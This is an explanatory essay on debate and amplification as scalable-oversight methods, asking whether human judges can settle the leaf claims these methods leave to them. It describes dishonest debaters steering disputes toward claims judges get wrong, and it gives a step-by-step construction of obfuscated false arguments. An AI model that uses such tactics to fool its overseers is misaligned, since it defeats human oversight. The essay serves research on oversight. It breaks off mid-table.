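# Can human judges reliably settle the small claims that debate and amplification leave to them?

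## What debate and amplification leave for a person to decide

Debate and amplification are proposed methods for supervising AI systems on questions that a human supervisor could not answer, or even check, alone. They are part of scalable oversight, the study of how people with limited time and knowledge can still tell good AI output from bad. Researchers at OpenAI published both proposals in 2018. Each method repeatedly breaks a hard question into smaller ones until what remains is a claim that a person can settle directly. No theorem establishes whether people settle such claims correctly. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, call this "an empirical question".

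Debate and amplification are needed because of how models are trained. Developers teach a model partly by asking people to rate its output, and the model learns to produce whatever earns high ratings. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves, such as labelling a photograph. Few people could steer a robot through a backflip, but anyone can see whether it worked. For other tasks, a person cannot even recognise success. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives the example of code that human judges read without being able to tell whether it will run. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that carries out a whole project in quantitative social science. The agent makes many decisions that could reasonably have gone another way, and it may break unwritten rules, such as the rule against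 computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then analysing only the most surprising one. The case for checking parts is that even an expert would struggle to judge the finished project as a whole, but could probably judge a single decision if someone pointed to it.

### Where a human answer enters

In a debate, two AI systems see the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge who knows less than they do decides which of them said the most true and useful things. Only one side can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, a claim that Irving and colleagues make explicitly. Developers need the judge's verdicts only during training; afterwards the system can give its opening answer without a debate. In many experiments, people play the debaters and the experimenters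 assign the sides, so one debater has to defend a falsehood.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, gave that name to a set-up in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer, which is right half the time. No opponent points out what the expert left out. The judge questions the expert and then chooses between two answers, so here too the person decides the whole question. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training on human ratings, where a model can learn to sound right without being right.

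In amplification, as *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes it, a person chooses how to split a question into subquestions, copies of an AI system answer them, and the person decides what the answers add up to. The system then trains on the combined answers so that it can help with harder questions in the next round. Early in training, when the system's answers are still useless, the person also answers the simplest questions without help, and the system learns to copy those answers. The method worked on puzzles such as finding the shortest path through a network. But Christiano and colleagues used a hand-written algorithm in place of the person and supplied correct answers to the simplest questions automatically, so the experiments did not test how well people would do.

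Because human time is scarce, both proposals include another model that learns to imitate the person and stands in for them most of the time. A model that imitates the person well enough to be useful will also reproduce their habitual mistakes.

### The holiday debate

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on vacation. One system, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time. Bob counters that expedited passport service takes only two weeks (the paper's figure, which may not match current waiting times).

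The debate continues until one debater resigns because they no longer expect any further statement to change the judge's mind. The judge's certainty is a poor signal for stopping. After Bob's first answer, the judge might have felt sure of Bali, having forgotten about passports, and after Alice's reply, the judge might have felt sure of Alaska, never having heard of expedited passport service. Debaters also may not change their answers. If Alice had switched from Alaska to Hawaii on her second turn, Bob should have won, since Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska.

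These four statements run down one branch of an argument tree. An argument tree is a main claim with the subclaims that support it, the claims that support those, and so on down to the leaf claims, which nobody breaks down further and which the judge must settle. The paper gives only the four statements. With some of their unstated supports filled in, the tree behind Bob's answer might look like this:

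- Bali is the better destination for this trip.
  - Bali would suit the traveller better than Alaska.
    - Bali is warmer in the month of the trip.
    - For this traveller, warmth outweighs what Alaska has to offer.
  - The traveller can get to Bali in time.
    - Expedited passport service takes two weeks.
    - The flight leaves in five weeks.
    - If both of those are true, the passport will arrive before the flight.

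The five claims at the lowest level are the leaves. By Bob's last statement, the question has narrowed from which holiday is best to how long an office takes to issue a passport.

Amplification would split the same question into subquestions. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes listed which climates the traveller likes, what flights cost, whether the trip requires a passport and whether the passport is ready. Nobody disputes the answers, and the person needs all of them before combining them into a recommendation.

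### Four kinds of leaf claim

How long passport service takes is a fact about the world, which the judge has to know or look up. Bob might instead show the passport office's web page with the words "two weeks" on it. That turns the leaf into a quote, a claim about what a source says. Quotes are easier to settle but prove less, since the page may be out of date. Michael and colleagues built their experiments around quotes. The debaters had read a story that the judge could not see, and the software highlighted every passage they copied from it word for word, so the judge could trust the wording and had to decide only what it showed.

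The claim that the passport will arrive before the flight, given the other two claims, is an inference step. An inference step can hold even when its premises are false, and a judge can sometimes check it without understanding the subject. Irving and colleagues give an extreme example, in which the judge has never studied category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. Two debaters agree that a certain "free functor" is the left adjoint of a "forgetful functor", that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. One debater, Alice, denies that the free functor is therefore unique. The judge can see from the form of the argument alone that she is wrong. Irving and colleagues concede that the example will make readers uneasy, and ask whether people are any good at this kind of checking.

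Whether warmth outweighs Alaska's attractions is an evaluation, a judgement that something is good, or good enough. Christiano and colleagues encounter many evaluations when they break down a comparison of two designs for a city's public transport. The questions near the bottom of their tree include which effects on the landscape matter most and how to weigh costs now against costs later. Looking things up can help answer these questions but not settle them, and two careful people may answer them differently.

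Some leaves combine more than one kind of claim. Li and colleagues give the example of a subclaim that a particular published paper is correct and supports a given conclusion. To settle it, a judge has to check a fact (are the paper's results right?), a quote (what does the paper report?) and an inference (does the conclusion follow?), and could make a mistake on any of them. The claim could also be split further, so where the tree ends is partly the designer's choice.

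### One path or the whole tree

The most thorough procedure would be to write out every argument and counterargument and have a person judge the claim at the end of every branch. UK AISI's outline of a safety argument based on debate treats this as the standard that debate should match with a fraction of the work. A debate follows only one path through these arguments. The reasoning is by analogy with Go, where a single game between two strong players is good evidence of which is better, although it covers a tiny part of all possible play. The strength of that evidence depends on the players' skill. If the honest debater takes the dispute down the wrong branch, the judge can settle the last claim correctly and still endorse the wrong answer.

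Li and colleagues calculate how many human judgements this can save. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 published papers on the subject support it, and Alice asserts that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 are wrong. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because picking one of the 66 at random gives him a slightly better than one in four chance of catching her. The chosen subclaim then breaks down in the same way, and a person judges only the claim at the end. With three such levels, the full tree has 99 × 99 × 99 leaves, close to a million. Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lying Alice in one run of the debate, and a 99 per cent chance over about 300 runs, each ending in one human judgement. If Alice had asserted that exactly 50 papers supported her, one wrong paper would overturn the result and Bob would have to check all 50.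 The rules let Bob object to an argument that fragile, in which case Alice loses.

The calculation assumes the judge's answers are correct. A judge who rejected one true leaf in a hundred would find fault with an honest Alice about three times in 300 runs.

Fewer judgements are enough when one debater can find the other's error. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. For a computation of a million elementary steps, the judge reads about 23 bits, 20 to locate the step and three to check it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) has a similar result for human judgements, in which the number needed stays fixed however long the task is. A person might see only a few sentences of a legal contract.

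Human error therefore affects the two methods differently. Amplification draws on many leaf answers, and the damage from a wrong one depends on how the person combines them. Suppose a conclusion needs 20 leaves to be right and people settle each with 95 per cent accuracy, independently. All 20 will be right only 36 per cent of the time. If the conclusion needs only a majority of the 20, it is almost always safe. In a debate that ends on one leaf, the same accuracy would give one wrong verdict in 20 if that leaf were typical. But the debaters choose where the argument goes, and a dishonest debater does best by steering it towards a claim that the judge will get wrong. People may therefore be less accurate on the small claims that decide debates than on small claims in general.

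### What an accuracy figure measures

Leaf claims are the small claims that debate and amplification leave to a judge. Leaf accuracy is the share of these claims that judges settle correctly, and whole-question accuracy is the share of main questions they answer correctly. Most experiments report only whole-question accuracy, and many have no identifiable leaf claim. Michael and colleagues restricted their results to questions that needed more than one or two sentences of context from the story. In Anthropic's 2023 debate project, the judge weighed the entire transcript, with no explicit tree of claims. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people read three turns from each debater and then chose between two statements.

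A wrong verdict in such a design is not always the judge's fault. Michael and colleagues attribute 46 per cent of the errors in their human debates to the honest debater, who missed an argument or a piece of evidence. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) also attributes most wrong verdicts in debates to the correct debater, who often failed to quote a passage that would have settled the matter. A correct verdict also doesn't prove that the judge understood the evidence, since a judge choosing between two answers will be right about half the time even after misunderstanding every quote.

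It also matters whether judges make the same mistakes. Random errors vary between judges or occasions, so asking more people averages them out. Systematic errors are mistakes that most judges make on the same question, so asking more people repeats them. Five judges who are each right 80 per cent of the time will reach a correct majority 94 per cent of the time if they err independently, but only 80 per cent of the time if the same questions fool all five. AI judges come close to the second case. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations above 0.94 in juries of one small model, and mixing different models did not make the errors independent. People differ from one another more than copies of a model do, but they share limits of attention, habits of reasoning and moral blind spots. UK AISI expects random errors to average out during training, so systematic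 error is the remaining concern.

Researchers take three broad positions on how much this threatens debate and amplification. The first is that an ordinary person can make these small checks, which was the hope behind OpenAI's 2018 description of disputes that narrow to a claim "simple enough for direct judging". Sceptics expect human oversight to fail at this last step, either because even the simplest argument is too complex for any judge or because judges have blind spots that training cannot remove. Bowman's *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* leaves both possibilities open. The third position, set out in UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, is that judges will get some of the small claims wrong, that nobody can identify which ones beforehand, and that the scheme must be designed to tolerate those errors.

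## The view that small checks are within an ordinary person's reach

On the hopeful view, a debate can start from a question far too hard for the judge and end on a claim that almost anyone could settle. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to a novice at the board game Go. If AlphaZero, DeepMind's superhuman Go program, shows the novice its best move, the novice can't tell whether it is good. But a second copy of the program can play the strongest reply, the first copy can answer that, and so on until the game is over. Then the novice only has to check that both sides kept to the rules and count the score.

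### How a dispute narrows

Debates narrow because a debater can win by refuting a single part of the other side's argument. In competitive debating, speakers lose marks if they leave any opposing point unanswered. Under the rules that Irving and colleagues propose, however, a liar gains nothing by making more points. If Bob makes five and Alice shows that one is false, Bob loses. So Alice attacks the weakest point she can find, the next exchange concerns only that point, and Bob's defence of it gives her something smaller to attack.

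"AI Safety via Debate" describes a website where people could try debate for themselves. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, but the judge doesn't. The players argue about what it shows, and each may reveal one pixel, the only thing in the game that neither can lie about. Suppose Alice truthfully says that the picture shows a cat, and marks a small rectangle that she says is centred on the cat's green eye. Bob has to argue for a dog, so he can't agree that it is a green eye and calls it a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now has to explain that too, and eventually they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, which Alice reveals.

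Bob has to make each lie fit the facts around it, while Alice can answer by looking at the picture. This is the intuition behind debate's premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If the premise holds, a debater trained only to win should learn to be honest, because a capable opponent will expose any dishonesty. In informal play, the honest player usually won. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which calls for experiments on human judges, warns that this may be due more to the limits of human liars than to debate itself. For example, a judge could give each player 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible. A human liar would struggle to do this, but an AI might not.

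The same paper explains why the judge can be weaker than the debaters. Following an argument is easier than inventing it, so a judge who would never have thought of either side's statements can still check whether each side's statements agree with one another and with known facts.

Debates do not narrow to small claims by themselves, however. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes trials at OpenAI in 2019 in which people debated in free text. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them and kept returning to their most persuasive point, and even able judges who spent about an hour on a debate were unreliable. The team therefore wrote rules that force debates to narrow. Each debater supports a position with two to four short claims, the other side objects to some of them, and the next round covers only one disputed objection. Whoever wins the last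 round wins the debate. The judge may assume that one debater is completely honest, and so can treat anything both sides accept as true and decide the debate on one exposed lie. Barnes and colleagues expected this to work better on unfamiliar subjects than asking the judge to weigh two large arguments. They aimed for judges to get more than 90 per cent of whole questions right, spending at most ten minutes on each.

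### How a weak judge can referee hard problems

Irving and colleagues support the intuition with an analogy from computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with an algorithm, H, that reads a statement and answers true or false. H must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of what it reads. There is no limit on the debaters' computing power. The table shows which questions, q, such a judge can decide as the debate gets longer, where ∃ means "there is some" and ∀ means "for every".

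| Who speaks before H decides | When the answer is yes | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | H(q) | P |
| Alice | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| Alice, then Bob | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| Both, for a number of turns that grows polynomially with the length of q | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

Without help, H can decide only the questions it can solve itself. If Alice may speak first, H can also decide questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as whether a puzzle has a solution. The third row is the shortest form of the holiday debate. Alice names a destination x, Bob names another destination y, and H says which is better. If Bob can't name a better destination, Alice's choice is the best one, and H has compared only one pair.

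More turns add more layers of "there is some" and "for every". The last row, PSPACE, contains every problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. H is equally simple in every row, and only the length of the debate changes.

An example from Barnes and colleagues, about counting primes, shows how debate shifts work from the judge to the debaters. The dishonest debater says there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest debater says eight. The dishonest debater has to divide up the total, and claims five primes up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. Only the first figure is wrong, so the honest debater objects to it. The dishonest debater then claims two primes from 6 to 10. There is only one, 7, and the judge can confirm that by checking five numbers.

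Irving and colleagues keep halving the range until one number is left. If that number is 9, for example, the dishonest debater must call it prime, and the judge can divide it by 3. The honest debater always has something to object to, because two correct halves cannot add up to a wrong total. A count up to a billion takes about 30 halvings, so the judge checks about 30 additions and whether one number is prime.

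The same method can check a long simulation. The debaters keep halving the stretch of time in dispute until they disagree about only one step. But this works only if every step follows exactly from the one before. If the steps involve chance, a dishonest debater can combine chance events that are each believable but almost impossible together. A judge could then be right about every step and still accept a false result. Irving and colleagues leave this problem open.

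### What the analogy assumes about the judge

The judge in this theory is, as Irving and colleagues put it, "limited but free of error". This judge may be unable to count the primes up to a billion, but it never mistakes a composite number for a prime. A person might mistake 91 for a prime, because it looks like one, although it is 7 × 13. A debater who knew that the judge would miss this could arrange the false count so that the halving ended on 91, and would win.

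Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They infer that above some level of judging ability, only the debaters' skill limits what debate can do, but they say it is unknown whether people are above that level. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell add that debate might correct the biases of a strong judge and worsen those of a weak one. So the view does not require that a person picked at random be a good enough judge. Some amateurs forecast world events much better than their peers, and Irving and Askell hope that researchers could find or train "superjudges" in the same way.

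Later theory models the judge as a human oracle, which the debaters and the judge's procedure can consult about individual claims. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about this work, gives the example of an AI system that reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The system must leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, and deciding whether a flaw is clear takes human judgement. The system predicts what a human expert would say about each study, its opponent disputes one prediction, and a person rules on that one. The aim is to train the system as well as if people had ruled on every study.

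That is a large saving, but it also means debate inherits the oracle's mistakes. If experts reliably overlook a certain kind of flaw, the system wins by predicting that they will overlook it. Li and colleagues observe that all earlier theoretical work on debate treats human judgement this way, as a black box that returns answers.

The post also gives a reason to expect that hard work can always be split into steps a person can judge. Human judgement and the AI system's work are both computations. According to the extended Church–Turing thesis, a widely held conjecture, any computation can be run on a simple standard computer with at most a polynomial slow-down. So a version of the system's reasoning in human-sized steps should exist. The post concedes that this version may be far too long to write out. If the slow-down were a square, a million steps for the system would become a trillion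 for a person. The thesis is about what can be computed, so it doesn't show how often people would get the steps wrong.

Some recent theory no longer assumes a perfect judge. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person checks one model's answer over several rounds and may carry out a check wrongly. The guarantee depends on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake in doing it. Anyone applying the result has to supply both rates for their own case, which in practice means measuring them. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) raises a different objection. It calls the step from the PSPACE result to human supervision of such powerful models "tempting", but argues that the theory should centre on what systems can learn.

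### A judge that sees six pixels

In the only experiment that Irving and colleagues reported in full, the judge was a small neural network, and no people or language were involved. The network had been trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few bright pixels chosen at random. Two AI debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing bright pixels until the judge had seen six, or four in a harder version. Before each move, a search program tried 10,000 continuations and used the judge itself to score them, so the dishonest debater could find and exploit the judge's particular weaknesses.

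| What the judge saw | Right digit, 6 pixels | Right digit, 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels, no debate | 59.4% | 48.2% |
| Debate in which the liar need not name a digit | 74.4% | 59.7% |
| Debate in which the liar names a digit first | 88.9% | 85.2% |

These figures measure accuracy on the whole question. The first two rows are the most comparable because the judge chose among all ten digits in both. Between them, debate added 15 points with six pixels and about 11 with four. In the last row, the judge chose only between the two digits the debaters had named, which made the task easier. However, the experimenters let the liar try all nine false digits on every image and counted a loss if any of them worked. Most of the benefit with four pixels came from making the liar commit to one digit.

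When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes were scattered across the digits. In debates, the liar exploited the judge's systematic errors. Its successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, because it could easily persuade the judge that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. The rules let debaters show only bright pixels, so an honest debater could not disprove an 8 by showing a dark pixel where an 8 would be bright. Irving and colleagues suspect that this contributed to the errors.

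A pixel is about as easy to check as a leaf claim can be. It has one position and one brightness, the debaters cannot misreport it, and reading it takes no expertise or interpretation. Leaf accuracy was in effect 100 per cent by design. The experiment tested whether a weak judge could reach the right answer from a few true leaf claims when an opponent had picked half of them, and usually it could. More recent work has replaced the digits with language. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a weaker judge uses a critic's argument to rate a stronger model's whole answer to a problem, rather than any single leaf claim.

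### How little the judge has to read

The strongest recent support for the hopeful view concerns how much a judge must check. In February 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect to be sure of reaching the right verdict when the honest debater plays well. The count includes the bits inspected in both the input and the debate transcript, but not the transcript's full length or the debaters' own work, both of which may be enormous.

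The number stays small because the debaters do the searching. In the million-step computation, Bob pointed to one of Alice's steps, and the judge read only 23 bits. Each step is a gate, which combines two bits into one; an AND gate, for example, gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. The judge checks that three of the bits, the disputed gate's two inputs and its output, fit the rule for that kind of gate. The other 20 bits are the gate's number, the only part that gets longer as the computation grows, so the judge would read just ten more bits for a computation a thousand times larger.

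Brown-Cohen and colleagues then apply the trick to the judge. In an ordinary debate, the judge might have to work through a long transcript. Alice can write out that reasoning too, step by step, and Bob can point to a slip in it. So any problem that debate can decide efficiently can also be decided with a number of queries that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. This bound can't be improved much, because if the answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge must read at least about that many bits. Letting the judge choose at random what to read saves at most a few bits.

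Nearly all of these bits identify a single step, which is all the overseer has to judge. An overseer with an hour to check a computation of a million steps could give each step less than four milliseconds. After a debate, the overseer can use the whole hour on one step, have a panel of people each look at it separately, or pay a specialist to check it. A leaf claim in ordinary language takes more reading than three bits, but the saving in effort is similar.

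Counting queries does not show that the answers are right, though. The proof assumes that the judge applies the gate's rule correctly, and one mistake there reverses the verdict. The judge has no such rule to look up for a claim like "this study has no clear methodological flaw." Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many queries the judge would need when the queries concern human values, and whether debates between real language models would need as few.

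Extra time should reduce mistakes made in haste, and extra judges reduce random error, but neither is sure to help a judge who starts with a false belief. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already thinks. A judge with this bias might reject a true premise that both debaters accept. Irving and colleagues cite two studies in which time pressure affected the bias and one in which it did not, so even a full hour on a single claim may not remove it.

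## The view that the last step is where human oversight fails

A sceptic can accept that debates narrow to one small claim and still expect the method to fail on that claim. Such sceptics reject the hope, described by Bowman, that any answer people rely on ultimately rests on something "the human fully understood". If the human misunderstood it, no later step corrects the mistake. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, write that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement", and that the person who makes the final judgement is fast becoming a weak point in the process.

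Four separate arguments support this view. The small claims may be as hard to judge as the original question. People may make predictable mistakes about them. The claims may have no single right reading. Finally, a false argument may be so large that nobody can say which claim in it is wrong, in which case debate would fail even if the judge never made a mistake.

### A premise that supporters leave open

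Debate's own supporters do not know whether people judge well enough for it to work. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell add that the ability a judge needs might vary so much between questions that even a strong judge would fall short on many of them.

People's ability as judges is also hard to test, because an experiment needs questions with known answers, while debate is meant for questions that people have no other way to answer. An honest debater may also win only because people are poor liars, as in the game with the photograph. Irving and Askell therefore worry most that an experiment will make a method look as if it works when it does not. If people turn out to judge some kinds of question badly, Irving and Askell would give up on those questions and train AI systems not to pretend to answer them, but someone would first have to know which kinds they are.

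### Splitting a question may not make it easier

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how splitting should work. One AI system writes a large change to a program, and another objects that a function in it returns the wrong value. They narrow the dispute to a single call to a library of ready-made code, and then to whether the library's documentation matches the version in use. The judge looks up the version without having to understand the program.

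Many disputes may not end in a claim as easy to check as a version number. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider research into whether a new AI system is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues a goal of its own. One small part of that research is deciding how much an experiment on a different model, deliberately trained to misbehave, reveals about the new system. Experts could disagree about this, and a wrong answer could invalidate every safety assessment that cites the experiment. This question is narrower than whether the new system is scheming, but answering it takes much the same expertise.

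Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, explain why expertise is hard to split up. Experts can be justifiably 90 per cent sure of many things that they couldn't prove in a reasonable time using steps a layperson can check. They reason with concepts that stand for a lot of knowledge and that they trust partly from experience. A layperson can't judge the steps that rely on these concepts, and spelling the concepts out may make the argument far too long.

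Some critics argue from ordinary office work that people are bad at dividing intellectual problems. They expect a lawyer and a business owner working together to write a worse contract than an owner who also knows the law. They accept that production lines and markets divide work well, but argue that repeated splitting needs almost every question to be divisible, and that one that isn't can spoil the result. The research organisation Ought tried splitting with people, who worked on a problem in short turns and left notes for whoever came next. A participant's account in *solving math problems by relay* compares this to returning to one's own abandoned work, because without the right notes, each turn began with working out what had already happened. That is evidence about how well people divide a problem, but it is little evidence of how accurately they settle the small claims left at the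 end.

This objection defeats debate only if the leaves that decide debates are about as hard for the judge as the whole question. Bowkis and colleagues, who raise the problem, also give the usual reply that splitting a question is still useful as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole. They consider it an open question how far this holds for safety research. Researchers could test it by having the same laypeople judge whole questions and the leaves below them, and having specialists judge the same leaves. If the laypeople judged the leaves no more accurately than the whole questions, and the specialists judged the leaves much more accurately than the laypeople did, the sceptics would be right.

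### Debaters can learn which mistakes people make

Irving and Askell cite an experiment in which researchers answered real job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, giving some white-sounding names and others African American-sounding names. Changing only the name significantly changed the chance of a reply. Whether to call an applicant back is a small question, and the employers' errors tended in the same direction.

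A majority vote can even make such errors more likely. If only 40 per cent of people would judge a claim correctly, the majority of 101 independent judges will reach the correct answer about 2 per cent of the time.

Training rewards a dishonest debater for finding claims that most people get wrong. UK AISI therefore distinguishes the questions people normally encounter from those that trained debaters would ask. Suppose people are wrong about one ordinary question in a thousand. If debaters learned to steer disputes towards the questions people get wrong, judges could be wrong nearly every time. Developers could see which questions the debaters were asking, but they would need another source of truth to know which answers were wrong.

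All of this can happen even if the AI system doesn't intend to deceive. Bowkis and colleagues point out that training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Some of those may be mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't look for them. In their example, an AI researcher writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

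The objection succeeds only if judges are biased, debaters can predict the judges' errors and steer a real dispute towards one, and the judge keeps making that error after the opponent points it out. Defenders of debate hope that the opponent can correct the judge. Irving and Askell suggest that an argument for rejecting an applicant because of their name would look obviously racist once someone had to state it, and that this might change some judges' minds.

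Other judges might not notice or care. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors, and *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports a test of whether deliberate rhetorical strategies give one side an advantage. The most informative experiment would let debaters practise against a group of judges, then compare how accurately those judges assess claims the debaters chose and similar claims picked at random.

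### A claim may have more than one right reading

Even a claim as simple as "Expedited passport service takes two weeks" can be ambiguous, because the two weeks could start when the traveller posts the application or when the office receives it. Bob could use the first meaning to show that the passport will arrive in time, then switch to the second when Alice checks the office's figures. Barnes and Christiano list this among the problems in their trials. A dishonest debater can make a vague statement early and later choose whichever meaning is most convenient. Other sentences, such as "The King of France is bald", are not clearly true or false on any reading, because France has no king. Barnes and Christiano therefore asked which of two answers was better rather than whether a claim was true.

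A judge can also misread a claim without anyone intending it. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate between computer scientists about whether two classes of problems, P and BPP, are probably equal. P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, and BPP those it can solve quickly if it may use random numbers and occasionally be wrong. The debaters could show the judge, a layperson, short excerpts from definitions on Wikipedia. The judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The honest debater couldn't tell what the judge was thinking, and so never corrected the misunderstanding. In a second debate, about how fast quantum computers can solve a standard logic problem, the judge could ask questions throughout. That judge and several people who read the transcript all identified the honest debater. Two debates on different questions are weak evidence, but letting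 the first judge ask questions might have prevented the failure.

The main defence against deliberate vagueness is cross-examination. Whenever an AI debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant, and because the copy hasn't seen the rest of the debate, it can't tailor its answer to the later arguments. A vague debater must either settle on a meaning in advance or risk a contradiction that the opponent can show to the judge. Barnes and Christiano could not copy their human debaters, so one solution was to bring in a teammate who had read the debate only up to that statement.

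Cross-examination can establish what a debater meant by "a clear methodological flaw", but not how bad a flaw has to be to count as clear. Sometimes the right answer also depends on whom the question is about. Irving and Askell give the example of a trust game, in which one player hands money to another, who decides how much to give back. Returning at least half may be the correct choice in one community but not in another.

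Ordinary vagueness is a weak objection, because debaters can clear it up. Sceptics need claims that careful judges still disagree on after every clarification and that change the outcome of the debate. A study could record how each judge understood a claim, clarify the claim, and measure how much of the disagreement disappears.

### A false argument can be too large to search

Halving worked for counting primes because the honest debater could count each half and so always knew which figure was wrong. Real debaters have limited computing power. Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it has smaller prime factors without finding them. In a slightly adapted version of the example, a liar says that it has no such factors, then splits this into two claims, that there are none below some number X and none from X up to the square root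 of RSA-2048. At least one claim must be false. If the honest debater could reliably tell which, repeating the split would reveal a factor, but nobody has factored RSA-2048.

The honest debater can offer a proof that the quick test works. The liar replies that some step in the proof must be wrong, though it is impossible to say which one, and this is the same complaint the honest debater makes about the liar's argument. Barnes and Christiano think a judge might avoid being fooled in this case, because checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number.

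The team's physics debates, which included problems about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string, had no such giveaway. The team chose judges who had passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong. For every physics question they studied, Barnes and Christiano could apparently build a tree of plausible claims supporting the wrong answer. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was false, but could not tell at the early branches which half of the tree contained the mistake. There seemed to be no easy way to find it without reading every claim. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

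They also describe how to make one. To defend a false claim F, a liar picks a claim A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both A and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, but neither debater knows which. The liar then defends each in a similar way, with two more uncertain claims, B and C. In the table, ⇒ means "implies", and "P ⇒ Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false.

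| Leaf claim | When it is false |
|---|---|
| B ⇒ A | A is false and B is true |
| (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A | A is false and B is false |
| C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | A is true and C is true |
| (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | A is true and C is false |

Together, the four leaves prove F, and exactly one of them is false. Another round of splitting gives eight leaves, still with one false. After ten rounds in all there are 1,024, and a perfect judge who checks one at random will find nothing wrong 1,023 times out of 1,024. A judge who checks them all but wrongly rejects one true claim in a hundred would raise about ten false alarms, when there is only one real error.

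Honest arguments can be just as unwieldy. In one honest physics argument, less than half of the tree contained about 30 claims, and the two sides' probabilities for a leaf were never further apart than 100 per cent and 96 per cent. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a leaf to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable.

They conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws would overturn it. Li and colleagues' count of published papers is robust in this way, because no single wrong paper would overturn Alice's conclusion. In the complexity analogy, this limits debate to roughly the problems for which a debater could write out a complete argument for the judge to check, instead of all of PSPACE. Amplification has a similar weakness, since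 a person may be unable to tell that they have split a question into parts the system can't answer.

The objection fails if the honest debater can find the flaw, or can convince the judge that a genuine argument of this kind would be easier to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues answer it with a form of debate in which the opponent gives each subclaim a probability and doesn't have to say which one is false. This form of debate also rejects some true arguments that depend on very precise probabilities. It is less clear how often the problem would arise in practice. When a reader asked in the discussion of *Debate update* whether other experts could find the flaws in the physics arguments, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically. Running that test, and repeating it with arguments written by AI debaters trained to win, would show whether the flaws are really hidden or only hard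 for one opponent to find.

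## The view that the scheme must absorb the judge's errors

Supporters of the third view assume that people will get some leaf claims wrong. They ask how many wrong answers a scheme can tolerate before its conclusions fail, and how to design schemes that tolerate more. Geoffrey Irving, one of debate's inventors, set out this view for UK AISI in May 2025 in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*.

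### How errors add up

Suppose ten leaf claims are all true and a judge settles each one independently. The table shows how often the judge will reach the conclusion they support if that conclusion requires all ten claims, any eight or any six.

| Accuracy on each leaf | Needs all ten | Needs any eight | Needs any six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 60% | 99% | over 99.9% |
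| 75% | 6% | 53% | 92% |

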